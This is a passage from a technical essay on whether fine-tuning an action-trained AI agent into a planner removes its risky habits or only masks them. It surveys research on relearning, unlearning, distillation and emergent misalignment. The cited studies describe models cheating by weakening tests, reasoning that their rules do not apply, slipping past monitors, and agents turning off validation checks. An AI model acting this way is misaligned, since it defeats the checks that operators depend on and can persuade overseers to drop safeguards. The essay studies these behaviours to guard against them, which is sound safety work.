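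Other reports don't isolate the effect of training to act. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) found higher accuracy and shorter outputs after reinforcement learning, but the training covered mathematics, code and alignment as well as agent tasks. *CARL* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved planning more than imitation did, but it attributes the difference to gaps in the example answers, an explanation that doesn't depend on the model having acted.

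*Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) reports the most informative experiment so far. An agent's final score combines its ability to reach a good position with its ability to finish the task from there. To separate the two, Liu and Qian had one checkpoint start a task and another take over. In each pair, one checkpoint was trained with supervised fine-tuning, and the other was also trained with reinforcement learning as an agent.

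One of Liu and Qian's tests comes close to comparing planners. In TravelPlanner, a model first collects information such as flights and hotels, then submits a travel plan. Liu and Qian ran each checkpoint to the end and cut the record just before its last output. They then gave the same record to both checkpoints, which each had up to four more steps to submit a plan. They did this for 180 tasks with models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

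At all three sizes, switching to the action-trained checkpoint for the final part helped more when an action-trained checkpoint had also done the first part. An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the action-trained model finds the billing job 60% of the time, the other model finds it 10% of the time, and neither can write a working plan without knowing about it. When it knows about the job, the action-trained model writes a working plan 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the other model.

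| Who investigates | Action-trained model writes the plan | Other model writes the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Action-trained model | 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% |
| Other model | 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% | 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% |

Action training improves plan writing by 18 points in the first row and 3 in the second, although each writer's skill is the same in both. The 15-point difference equals the gap in investigating times the gap in writing, or 0.5 × 0.3. In this example, a planner without action training could go from 5% to 30% just by working from an agent's investigation, which would leave it 18 points short of the 48% reached with action training.

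Liu and Qian measured the two abilities separately in ALFWorld, a simulated household. They took positions exactly two actions from success and had both checkpoints continue from copies of them. The action-trained checkpoint finished more often from these positions, and it also reached such positions about six times as often. Together, the two gaps explained most of the difference between the gains. ALFWorld measures actions, so applying this result to plans is an inference, but it suggests that a good share of what action training adds is the ability to find things out.

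The experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of action training. The second checkpoint in each pair had more training in total, and nobody used the same compute to train the first one with rewards for its plans. Supervised fine-tuning for agents also commonly uses records of agents at work, so even the checkpoint without reinforcement learning may have learned to imitate an agent.

That problem can begin in pretraining. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested software repair in nine checkpoints from the pretraining of a 30-billion-parameter model. Pretraining had five stages. The second added questions, answers and instructions but no records of agents. The third introduced text resembling such records and kept it until the end of pretraining. A finished base model of this kind has therefore been trained on a great deal of text resembling records of agents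 before any action training.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher and the founder of the nonprofit LawZero, has proposed Scientist AI, a system that would learn about the world without being rewarded for changing it. Like the planner Byrnes hoped for in 2019, it would learn by prediction. Bengio (2026) gives a formal argument for its safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

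The central component is the Predictor, which developers would train to estimate how probable a statement is, given all the evidence in its data. That data separates claims about the world from the fact that somebody made them. For example, "the migration will take six hours" would enter the data as something a salesman wrote, and the Predictor would have to estimate how likely it is to be true. It would likewise treat a statement of somebody's goals as evidence about that person, instead of adopting the goals.

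Bengio proved that, under certain assumptions about how training behaves, it is unlikely to produce a Predictor that remains dangerous when developers use it with safeguards. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio argues that such patterns are rare at the start of training and that training does not directly reward them.

To use a Predictor for planning, a company would need something else to propose plans. The Predictor would then estimate each plan's chances of success and of harm. Suppose one plan has a 90% chance of success and a 2% chance of losing records, and another has an 80% chance of success and a 0.1% chance of losing records. If the company rejected any plan with more than a 1% chance of losing records, it would choose the second plan.

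Gwern's objection about missing data applies here too, since a Predictor can't learn from text what nobody has ever tried. But if its probabilities are well calibrated, it should at least give uncertain estimates in such cases. If it gives a 50% chance that the billing job locks a table, the company knows to check before the weekend. Someone still has to do the checking, and a Predictor that gave uncertain estimates for too many steps would be safe but not very helpful.

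The guarantee covers dangers that arise inside the Predictor. Bengio notes that the guarantee doesn't rule out using the Predictor as part of an agent. A loop that proposes thousands of plans and keeps the one with the highest predicted success selects for results, and it might choose a plan whose risks the Predictor has underestimated. The safety argument also doesn't establish how good the plans would be compared with an agent's.

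### A test that would measure the loss

To measure what a planner loses without action training, researchers could train three versions of one base model on the same tasks:

| Version | What it does in training | What the reward measures |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Carries out the tasks itself | The result of its own actions |
| Executor-graded planner | Writes plans for a frozen executor | The executor's result |
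| Rubric-graded planner | Writes plans that nobody carries out | The text of the plan |

The base model should be taken from pretraining before the data includes any records of agents, like the second stage in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*. All three versions would get the same general reasoning training first. Afterwards they would get the same brief fine-tuning on the format of a plan, so that the agent doesn't score worse merely because it has never written plans for others.

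Each version should use the same total compute, including what the executor and the grader use. Even then, the versions may get different amounts of information to learn from. An agent might generate 20,000 tokens in one attempt at a migration, and the update can draw on all of them. A planner might write 500 tokens, after which the executor generates 20,000 that take just as much compute but give the planner only a single score. The researchers should therefore also compare the versions after equal numbers of attempts.

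In the test, all three would write plans for new tasks, and one executor that none of them had trained with would carry out every plan. In half of the tests, each planner would investigate for itself with read-only tools. In the other half, all three would get the same record of an investigation, as in Liu and Qian's experiment. Running both halves with and without replanning would show how much of any loss a developer could recover by replanning during use.

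The test would have to be large. If about 60% of plans succeed, the researchers would need roughly

2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,500

plans from each version in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five points. Using the same tasks for every version would reduce that number. They would also need several training runs for each version. In *Planner-R1*, the 8B model's training collapsed in three of five runs with one reward and in all five with a sparser one, so a single bad run could easily pass for a real difference.

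If the agent and the executor-graded planner did equally well and both beat the rubric-graded planner, planning would depend on feedback from results, but the planner wouldn't need to act to get that feedback. If the agent beat both, some of its planning skill would come from acting. Counting the risky steps in each version's plans would also show whether the planners that never acted are more careful.

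## Whether fine-tuning removes an agent's tendencies or masks them

A developer who wants an agent's planning skill without its riskier habits can fine-tune an agent checkpoint on thousands of careful plans. Suppose the model suggested reloading a failed table with the validation rules off in 20% of its migration plans before fine-tuning, and in fewer than 1% afterward. The plans would look the same whether fine-tuning had removed the tendency or masked it. If it was removed, the model would show or relearn it no more readily than a model that never had it. If it was masked, fine-tuning suppressed it in ordinary use but left its basis in the weights.

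Almost all the evidence comes from models that aren't planners, and much of it from small ones. It shows fairly clearly that fine-tuning can mask a skill. There is less evidence about habits, and it is more mixed.

### Telling removal from masking

The easiest test is to put the model in situations that its fine-tuning didn't cover. If the careful plans it was trained on were all about databases, the developer can ask for a plan to repair a web server, or show the model a long record of failed attempts before asking for a plan. If the shortcuts come back, the fine-tuning only masked the tendency. Their absence is weaker evidence that the tendency is gone, because the developer can't test every context.

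Another test uses activations, the numbers each layer of a model computes as it processes text. Researchers train a probe, usually a simple classifier, to read a piece of information from them. If a probe can still find the information that the original tendency relied on, fine-tuning hasn't erased that information. But a careful planner also has to recognise a shortcut to avoid it, so a successful probe doesn't prove that the tendency is still there.

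A relearning test trains the model on the suppressed behaviour again and checks whether it learns faster than a control that never had the behaviour. For a planner, the best control would be a copy of the same model from before action training, fine-tuned on the same careful plans. Suppose the control takes T₀ training steps to reach a 20% shortcut rate and the former agent takes T₁. The ratio T₀/T₁ should be about 1 if fine-tuning removed the tendency and larger if it only masked it.

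The former agent might also learn faster because it knows more about databases. To correct for this, the developer could teach both models a harmless new habit, such as ending each plan with a cost estimate. If the control needs 400 steps to learn the shortcut and the former agent needs 100, the former agent learns it 4 times as fast. If they need 300 and 200 steps to learn the cost estimate, general learning speed accounts for a factor of 1.5, which leaves a factor of 4/1.5 ≈ 2.7 for the tendency.

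### Abilities that fine-tuning only wrapped

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made an early case that fine-tuning mostly masks existing abilities. They argued that it tends to add a "wrapper", a small change on top of an ability that leaves it nearly intact.

In one experiment, a small model learned to count letters in a string, and practised almost entirely on the letter a. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count the letter b, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model could therefore get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. Several results suggest that it did:

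- It failed on new strings where the two counts were unrelated.
- A probe could still read the number of a's from its activations.
- When the researchers deleted 5 to 15 well-chosen neurons, it went back to counting a's.

Retraining the model to count a's took about 3,000 iterations, compared with 4,500 for a control that had first learned to count b's. Recovery took 100 to 1,000 iterations for models that had practised more on b before fine-tuning.

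Fine-tuning sometimes changed the underlying computation when the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was a tenth of the pretraining rate. It rarely did so at a hundredth of that rate.

Jain and colleagues then tried something closer to ordinary language. They trained models to write short children's stories with features such as a plot twist, and fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. In a relearning test, they trained the models on twists again and used another language model to count how many stories had one. These are four of the seven models:

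| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists filtered out of the fine-tuning data, larger learning rate | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomisation, larger learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and randomisation, smaller learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

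The model in the top row had never really stopped writing twists, so its fast recovery means little. The two models with randomisation are more informative because they started level with the control and still relearned faster. The samples were probably small, since nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth. The training loss is firmer evidence because it fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models, to a level that the control never reached.

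One could reply that this fine-tuning was not good enough. The developer could instead train the model until its outputs match those of a model that never learned the behaviour.

### Copying a model that never learned

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with two kinds of skill, language and arithmetic. For language, they trained a reference model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on the English alone. For arithmetic, the reference model learned all four operations, while the oracle saw extra English text in place of multiplication and division.

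They then trained the reference model to imitate the oracle, on text that used the unwanted skill as well as text that didn't. The training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in its usual form for distillation is

D = Σᵥ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) ),

where p(v) is the oracle's probability for the next token v and q(v) is the imitating model's. D is zero only if the two models give every token the same probability. For example, if the oracle gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 and "reload" 0.1, while the other model gives each 0.5, D is about 0.37. In the experiment, D fell almost to zero. As far as these texts could show, the reference model now behaved like one that had never learned Korean.

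As a control, the researchers trained a randomly initialised model to imitate the oracle in the same way, and D again fell almost to zero. They then trained the oracle and its two imitators on the missing skill for 500 steps. They repeated this at several learning rates and focused on the one that brought the skill back fastest, as someone trying to recover it would.

The former reference model relearned Korean and multiplication much faster than the oracle at every learning rate. The imitator that had started from random weights relearned them at close to the oracle's speed. This control rules out the possibility that the oracle's outputs had taught the skills to both imitators, so the difference had to come from what was in the weights before the imitation began.

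A toy model shows how fine-tuning can mask a skill without removing it. Let s = g · k, where s is how strongly the skill shows in the outputs, k is how well the weights store it, and g is a gate that controls how much of it reaches the outputs. The reference model starts with g = 1 and k = 1. Imitation training has to bring s to zero, and it can do so by reducing g to zero. Changing k then has no effect on the output, so the training puts no further pressure on k.

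Suppose someone trains for the skill again, with a constant push of 1 on s and a learning rate of 0.1. Each step raises g by 0.1 · k and k by 0.1 · g. After one step, the masked model has g = 0.1 and k = 1, so s = 0.1. A model that never learned the skill might start with g = k = 0.01, and one step raises both to 0.011, so s ≈ 0.0001. The two models' outputs were almost identical before the step, but afterwards the skill is about 800 times stronger in the masked model.

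The developer with the agent checkpoint could run the same procedure by training a planner from a checkpoint that had never been through action training, then training the former agent to imitate its plans. Both models would then be equally likely to write "stop and call the operations manager" when a table fails the comparison. Lee and colleagues' result means that even a perfect match wouldn't show that the agent's tendencies were gone, and a little training on the wrong examples a year later might bring them back.

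The experiment is limited evidence about planners. Korean made up half of the reference model's training, so the model probably stored it far more deeply than an agent stores a preference for one kind of step. The researchers also matched the outputs only on English and Korean text, and small differences on other text might have revealed the hidden skill. As a remedy, the control suggests moving the behaviour into new or partly randomised weights, as the paper's methods, Unlearn-and-Distill and UNDO, do.

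### Suppressed content can return after harmless training

In the experiments so far, researchers retrained the models on the same content they had suppressed, which a careful developer would not do to a planner. But suppressed content can also return when the new training data contain none of it, an effect called benign relearning.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a case in which researchers made a model forget a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then fine-tuned it on another model's descriptions of the characters. Afterward, the model could recall the passage again. The paper found that similar sentence structure matters more in such relearning than shared topic, which was the usual explanation but plays only a limited role. Fine-tuning on text with the same structure as the forgotten material changes the weights in nearly the same direction as fine-tuning on the material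 itself.

Image models have the same problem. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) summarises work in which most unlearning methods left image models able to recover forgotten categories after ordinary fine-tuning on data they were supposed to remember. Models retrained from scratch without those categories were robust to this. The paper also describes image generators that recovered an erased concept after fine-tuning on unrelated ones.

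If the structure of training data matters as much for habits as it does for facts, fine-tuning a planner on data that look like its earlier action training could revive old habits. For example, a company might fine-tune its planner on a year of command logs to teach it the names of the servers. Even if the logs contain no shortcuts, they have the same form (a command, its output, the next command) as the episodes in which the agent learned to take shortcuts. A policy document that discusses shortcuts at length might be safer because it doesn't have that form. Nobody appears to have tested this on a planner.

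Researchers have also planted hidden behaviours in language models on purpose and found that some of them survived safety training.

### Traits carried by the optimizer

Training involves more than the weights. The optimizer, the program that turns gradients into changes to the weights, usually keeps a running average of recent gradients:

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · gₜ.

Here gₜ is the gradient at step t, and β is often about 0.9. Each update uses the average m instead of the latest gradient alone. After the last batch of bad data, m still contains part of that batch's gradient, and the next updates apply it to the weights even if all the new data are clean.

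Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, studied this with a trait that is invisible in the data. A teacher model with a bias towards owls wrote lists of numbers, and a student model trained on them. Xu stopped this training and copied only the optimizer's running average, m, into a matching student that had learned from an unbiased teacher. Copying m did not immediately change the second student's weights or outputs, but as that student trained on clean data, its weights drifted away from those of an untouched copy. Copying both the weights and m reproduced almost the full effect on behaviour, while copying either alone did not.

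Later training also determined the effect of the stored trace. Xu continued training from the same point along three specially designed paths and measured how much the owl training changed the model's preference for owls, in log-likelihood. The average changes were −0.658, +0.008 and +0.658. On 42 ordinary training paths, the change was positive on 29 and negative on 13. A trace left by action training might therefore make a planner more or less cautious, depending on what the developer trains it on next.

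All three tests above would miss a trait that exists only in m, because such a trait doesn't affect outputs or activations, and a relearning test that starts with a fresh optimizer doesn't include m. The practical risk looks small, though, because a developer who begins fine-tuning from saved weights normally starts the optimizer's averages at zero, which deletes whatever they held. The risk is greater if planner training continues directly from action training with the same optimizer. Even then, a single gradient's share of m falls to 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003 of its original size after a hundred steps, and by then its effect is in the weights, where the tests could detect it. Xu also worked with language models of at most 1.1 billion parameters.

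### Are habits easier to overwrite than skills?

Fine-tuning might completely reverse an agent's preference for shortcuts, because that preference may require very little stored knowledge, unlike speaking Korean, which requires a great deal. The model can already handle a failed table with or without a shortcut and only has to select one.

A small preference would be easy to learn from scratch, so the control in a relearning test would pick it up quickly too. If the control needs 40 steps and the former agent needs 30, the fine-tuning has technically masked the habit, but the habit returns only ten steps sooner than if it had been removed. With a skill, the gap could be thousands of steps.

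Experiments on "emergent misalignment" show how quickly fine-tuning can reverse a trait. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, sometimes starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced this trait in OpenAI's GPT-4o with 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then fine-tuned the model on secure code, and after 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When they used correct health advice instead, 0.5% were misaligned.

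The two kinds of data may have had different effects. The model trained on secure code wrote less insecure code than the one trained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the original domain reverses the earlier training more fully, while data from another domain mainly suppresses its wider effects. This is a reason to include careful plans for the kinds of task the agent practised on in a planner's training data. But the researchers reported no relearning test, so even the secure code may only have masked the trait.

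Activations can also reveal tendencies that behavioural tests miss. "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" describes a pattern in the activations, called a "toxic persona" feature, that was stronger in every misaligned model examined. When only 5% of the training data was bad, this feature was noticeably more active, although the model gave no misaligned answers in the behavioural test. A developer might look for a similar feature that tracks shortcuts in an agent and check whether it fades during planner training.

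Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to train the trait back in. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model began behaving well within 40 examples of safe advice and continued to do so through the second round of risky advice. This looked better than removal, since the model now seemed to resist the trait.

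But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again in the second round, so the apparent resistance had come largely from the difference in length. Planner training could easily produce the same misleading result, because careful plans tend to be longer than careless ones. A model might learn to be careful only when it writes at length, and go back to taking shortcuts when the harness limits it to a five-line plan.

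### The closest thing to a relearning test for habits

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, measured relearning speed for several traits, including refusing harmful requests, emergent misalignment, and writing positive or negative film reviews. They trained models of 2 to 8 billion parameters in three stages:

1. They taught the model the trait, for a number of steps that varied between models.
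2. They trained it in the opposite direction until its behaviour returned to the original level. For most traits they allowed a difference of only 0.5 percentage points, and for misalignment 3 points.
3. They taught it the trait again and measured how quickly it learned.

In the second stage, a few training steps undid most of the misalignment, however long the model had trained on it. But in the third stage, models with more first-stage training relearned the traits faster, although all the models behaved the same at the start of that stage. This held for every trait and model tested.

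The researchers also measured the probability the models assigned to the original training text after the second stage. In all three runs with the 2-billion-parameter model and the longest first stage, each token of the bad advice was still about 20% more probable, on geometric average, than in the untouched model. Tokens of the safe refusals were about 40% more probable. The second stage may have caused some of this increase, because good advice has much the same subjects and format as bad advice. But in the refusal and film-review experiments, the probability rose steadily with the length of the first stage, so some of the first stage's influence seems to have remained.

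The explanation in Huang and colleagues separates two things that a behavioural score combines. The probability of any particular shortcut plan y is

P(y) = P(shortcut) · P(y | shortcut).

A behavioural test measures only the first factor, how often a model takes any shortcut. Suppose the former agent and a planner that has never acted both take some shortcut in 1% of plans. The former agent chooses the effective one, reloading with the validation rules off, in 70% of those cases. The other planner chooses it in only 5% and otherwise writes something that doesn't work. The former agent therefore uses the effective shortcut about once in 143 plans, and the other planner once in 2,000. If reinforcement learning resumes at those rates, the former agent will get its first reward for the shortcut much sooner.

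This is the best evidence that fine-tuning masks habits as well as skills, but it doesn't transfer directly to agents. The traits came from supervised fine-tuning with very small learning rates, and Huang and colleagues say their theory covers only that setting. The last stage also used the same kind of text as the first, so some of the extra speed may come from familiar wording. An agent learns its habits over far more training, which could make them harder to remove.

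### Making agents more cautious

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) studied a habit much closer to a planner's. All 19 open-weight models in the study had what the paper calls a "bias for action". When asked to raise a patient's dose of a drug, one model guessed the new dose and overwrote the existing order. After safety training, the same model asked what the dose should be.

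Plaut trained four of these models with direct preference optimization, a method that shows a model pairs of attempts and makes the better one more likely. Some models trained for safety first and then for helpfulness, which rewarded finishing the task. The study measured how much of the safety training survived with

persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help),

where each S is a safety score from 0 to 3. S_safe is the score after safety training alone, S_help after helpfulness training alone, and S_both after safety and then helpfulness training. With made-up scores of 2.5, 1.5 and 2.34, for instance, persistence would be 0.84 / 1.0 = 84%. The actual average was also 84%. In the reverse order, safety training overwrote almost all of the earlier helpfulness training, of which only 4% to 11% remained.

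Later helpfulness training, which rewarded finishing the task, restored little of the bias for action, which is encouraging for a developer who wants to make an agent cautious. But Plaut can't rule out that the helpfulness training was simply weak. The study also had no control without the bias, and no third stage to test whether models once trained for helpfulness would relearn it faster. It used one benchmark and models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

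Across all of Plaut's training methods, models became less helpful as they became safer, even when the training targeted both safety and helpfulness. That may matter less for a planner, because a good planner should often ask a question or offer options.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested a cautious character much more directly. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation, and then used reinforcement learning to reward breaking them. One training setup rewarded answers to harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the model without rule training gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests and the rule-trained models to 60%. After 120 steps, the rates were about equal. The rule-trained models also learned to cheat on programming tasks.

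Some of the training's effects did last. On a set of short written tasks unlike the programming environments, the rule-trained models still cheated less than the original. Khursheed and colleagues also list mixed results from other studies. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effects of training on documents about a model's principles lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. In other work, a small amount of conflicting data erased such effects.

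This evidence shows that a cautious character gives little protection if rewards later favour the opposite, which according to the policy-gradient argument could happen whenever a developer resumes action training. The original model learned the bad behaviour just as easily, so the evidence doesn't show that the cautious training had hidden an old tendency.

The relapse may also be harder to notice. In 92% of their harmful answers, the rule-trained models first reasoned that their rules didn't apply, for example because a weapon was small, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. Automatic monitors also caught a smaller share of the rule-trained models' cheating. A planner that had learned to value caution and then relearned shortcuts might explain that the validation rules are unnecessary for a temporary table. A busy operations manager could find that more convincing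 than an instruction to switch them off without a reason.

### When masking is good enough

If nobody trains the planner again, how easily it could relearn old tendencies does no harm by itself. A company that keeps the weights fixed and uses the planner only for database migrations mainly needs to know how it behaves on those migrations, which it can measure directly. If 3,000 test plans contain no dangerous shortcut, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%, because (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

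That figure applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Suppose one request in 500 comes after a failed comparison late on a Sunday, and the planner takes the shortcut in 30% of those cases. A random sample of 3,000 requests would include about six such cases, and the chance that the planner takes the shortcut in none of the six is 0.7⁶ ≈ 12%. The company would do better to write several hundred test requests about failures, where an agent's habits are most likely to show.

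Narrow contexts are also hard to maintain. The planner reads files, error messages and reports from the executor, and some of these may describe how an engineer once got around the same problem by turning off a check. Such text could bring out a masked tendency without further training. The developer can limit this by controlling what the planner reads, but a planner that reads less will miss things like the Saturday billing job.

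Fixed weights are also less common than they may seem, because developers update their models, customers fine-tune them on their own data, and anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. A developer who expects any of this needs to test before release how quickly the model relearns shortcuts, including when it is trained on harmless command logs. If the former agent relearns them much faster than the control, the developer should repeat the behavioural tests after every later round of training, since any round could bring the shortcuts back.

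## Separating planning skill from agent training

Fine-tuning an agent into a planner can leave the agent's tendencies in its weights, so a developer who wants only the planning skill may need different weights. The developer has four main options between training a planner from scratch and fine-tuning the agent: start from a checkpoint saved before action training, move the agent's behaviour into new weights, remove the changes that action training made, or train another model on the agent's written plans.

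### Branching from an earlier checkpoint

Developers save many checkpoints, so they usually have one from just before action training. Training it further on written plans, rubric rewards or executor rewards requires a second round of post-training and leaves the developer with two models to maintain. The resulting planner has never been rewarded for its own actions, but it lacks any planning skill that can be learned only by acting.

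The checkpoint may still have learned from agents, either from agents' records in its pretraining data or from fine-tuning on a stronger model's attempts, which can contain shortcuts.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) studies a task in which a model combines numbers to reach a target and also returns the code that tests its answer, so it can cheat by weakening the test. The researchers collected attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these, nearly 190, had cheated. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the same data, and it cheated in 4.7% of attempts before any reinforcement learning. Some of this tendency to cheat may have existed before the fine-tuning.

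A developer can avoid more of this material by branching earlier, but the compute required rises quickly. If agents' records first appear 60% of the way through pretraining, the developer has to repeat the remaining 40% with filtered data. It takes much less compute to fine-tune each candidate checkpoint briefly on the format of a plan, then count the shortcuts in a few hundred of its plans.

### Moving the agent's behaviour into new weights

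As Lee and colleagues found with Korean, a suppressed skill can stay hidden in a model's old weights, but a randomly initialised model doesn't inherit it. Their method Unlearn-and-Distill turns that finding into a procedure that doesn't need a model with a clean history:

1. Suppress the unwanted skill in the trained model with an ordinary unlearning method.
2. Train a randomly initialised network of the same design to match the suppressed model's token probabilities on unlabelled pretraining data.

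For the first step, Lee and colleagues tried three methods. One, MaxEnt, trains the model to assign equal probability to every possible next token in unwanted text and to predict normally elsewhere. It needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

After distillation, models relearned Korean, or multiplication and division, much more slowly than models that had only had the skill suppressed. Some were nearly as slow as a model trained without the skill. Distillation worked better when the suppression before it had worked well. Suppression with MaxEnt left the arithmetic model with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. Suppression with RMU left it with 62% and 6.8%, and distillation then gave less protection against relearning.

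Training a network from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

Here N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a network, β scales the noise, and α, from 0 to 1, sets how much of the old model to replace. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 that draws a noise value of −0.20 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.20) = 0.188. With α = 1 and β = 1, none of the old model remains. Distillation then repairs the copy until it regains 95% of the suppressed model's performance on the wanted skills, or until it has trained on the pretraining data once.

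Lee and colleagues measured robustness as the share of the gap between suppression alone and retraining on filtered data that UNDO closes. Suppose that after a relearning attack, a suppressed model scores 80% on multiplication, a retrained one 20% and an UNDO model 35%. UNDO has then closed (80 − 35)/(80 − 20) = 75% of the gap. Robustness rose roughly in proportion to compute for Korean, but for arithmetic it didn't improve meaningfully until α reached about 0.55.

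At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the compute. That is still most of the compute needed for pretraining, which is a lot to use for a more cautious planner unless the developer was going to distil the model anyway.

UNDO did less well in a more realistic test, removing knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons from the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B. It slowed relearning but lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 4.88% on average. Other methods showed a similar tradeoff between slowing relearning and preserving general knowledge. The researchers suspect that they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as in pretraining.

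Nobody has published a test of UNDO on a frontier model, or on a tendency rather than a skill or body of knowledge. Tendencies may be harder to handle. Korean text is easy to label, but whether it is reckless to reload a table with the validation rules off depends on whether the table holds customer records or is a scratch copy. The suppression step would also have to change which of two actions the agent chooses while preserving its knowledge of both.

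The distillation text also has to include many requests for plans, or the new network may never learn the agent's planning skill. If the suppressed agent still prefers shortcuts in some of those plans, the new network will learn that preference too.

### Subtracting what action training changed

A much cheaper idea is to work on the weights directly. Let Δ = θ_agent − θ_before be the change that action training made. A difference of this kind is called a task vector. The developer could use

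θ_new = θ_agent − λΔ,

but with λ = 1 this just gives back the earlier checkpoint, and smaller values take away some of the skill along with some of the habits.

To target only the shortcut habit, the developer could fine-tune a copy of the agent on plans full of shortcuts, measure how its weights change, and subtract that change from the original agent's weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of subtraction to make a language model write less toxic text. The method needs only a short round of fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning may produce shortcuts through different weights than action training did. Even if the agent then used fewer shortcuts, the developer would need a relearning test to show that the habit had been removed.

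Reinforcement learning seems to change relatively few weights, which is another reason for hope. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at 5% to 30%. But 5% of a 30-billion-parameter agent is still 1.5 billion weights. The same weights may help the model both to test a backup and to switch off a check, so the developer can't tell which to restore just from knowing which ones changed.

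### Keeping shortcuts in weights that can be deleted

Ward and colleagues avoid this problem by deciding during training where the model stores its shortcuts. Their method, GRAFT, freezes the original model and adds two adapters, "retain" and "forget", which are small sets of new neurons in every layer. The model attempts its tasks with both adapters switched on, and a monitor looks for cheating. If the monitor flags an attempt, training updates only the "forget" adapter, at double strength. Otherwise it updates both. The "retain" adapter also gets some extra training alone so that it still works after the developer deletes the "forget" adapter at the end.

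In GRAFT, the monitor never changes the reward, so training doesn't reward the model for hiding its cheating. In the number task, the monitor could recognise only one of three ways to cheat. When the researchers used it to penalise an 8-billion-parameter model, the model switched to another way and cheated in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts while it had both adapters, and in almost none once the forget adapter was removed. Its solve rate on a version of the task that didn't allow cheating was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

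Another experiment is closer to building a planner from an agent's work. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on frontier models' records of multi-step coding tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. They then instructed the trained models to cheat on 99 new tasks:

| Training | Cheated when told to |
|---|---|
| None | about 30% |
| Records with all cheating filtered out | about 30% |
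| Two adapters, both trained on everything, one then deleted | about 80% |
| GRAFT | 0% |

Perfect filtering didn't change how often the model cheated when told to, whereas GRAFT made it cheat less. Ward and colleagues point out that ignoring an instruction isn't always desirable. Without the instruction, most methods led to cheating in fewer than about 5% of tasks, so the test hardly distinguished them. The researchers also trained only one model per method.

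A developer has to set up GRAFT before the training that teaches the shortcuts, so GRAFT can't repair an existing agent. Useful skills can also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed, and GRAFT models often did worse at the intended task than models trained with a penalty. The reinforcement learning experiments used single-response tasks, which are much simpler than database work that takes a weekend.

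### A trait hidden in lists of numbers

The developer could instead leave the agent's weights unchanged, have the agent write thousands of plans, discard the bad ones and train another model on the rest. EAGLET's planner was first trained this way, using a stronger model's plans. Some bad plans may get past the filter. Subliminal learning, the effect behind Xu's owl experiment, could also pass the agent's traits to the new model through plans that seem unrelated to those traits.

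Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment:

1. They told a teacher model that it loved cats, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student was the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction about cats.
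4. They asked the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

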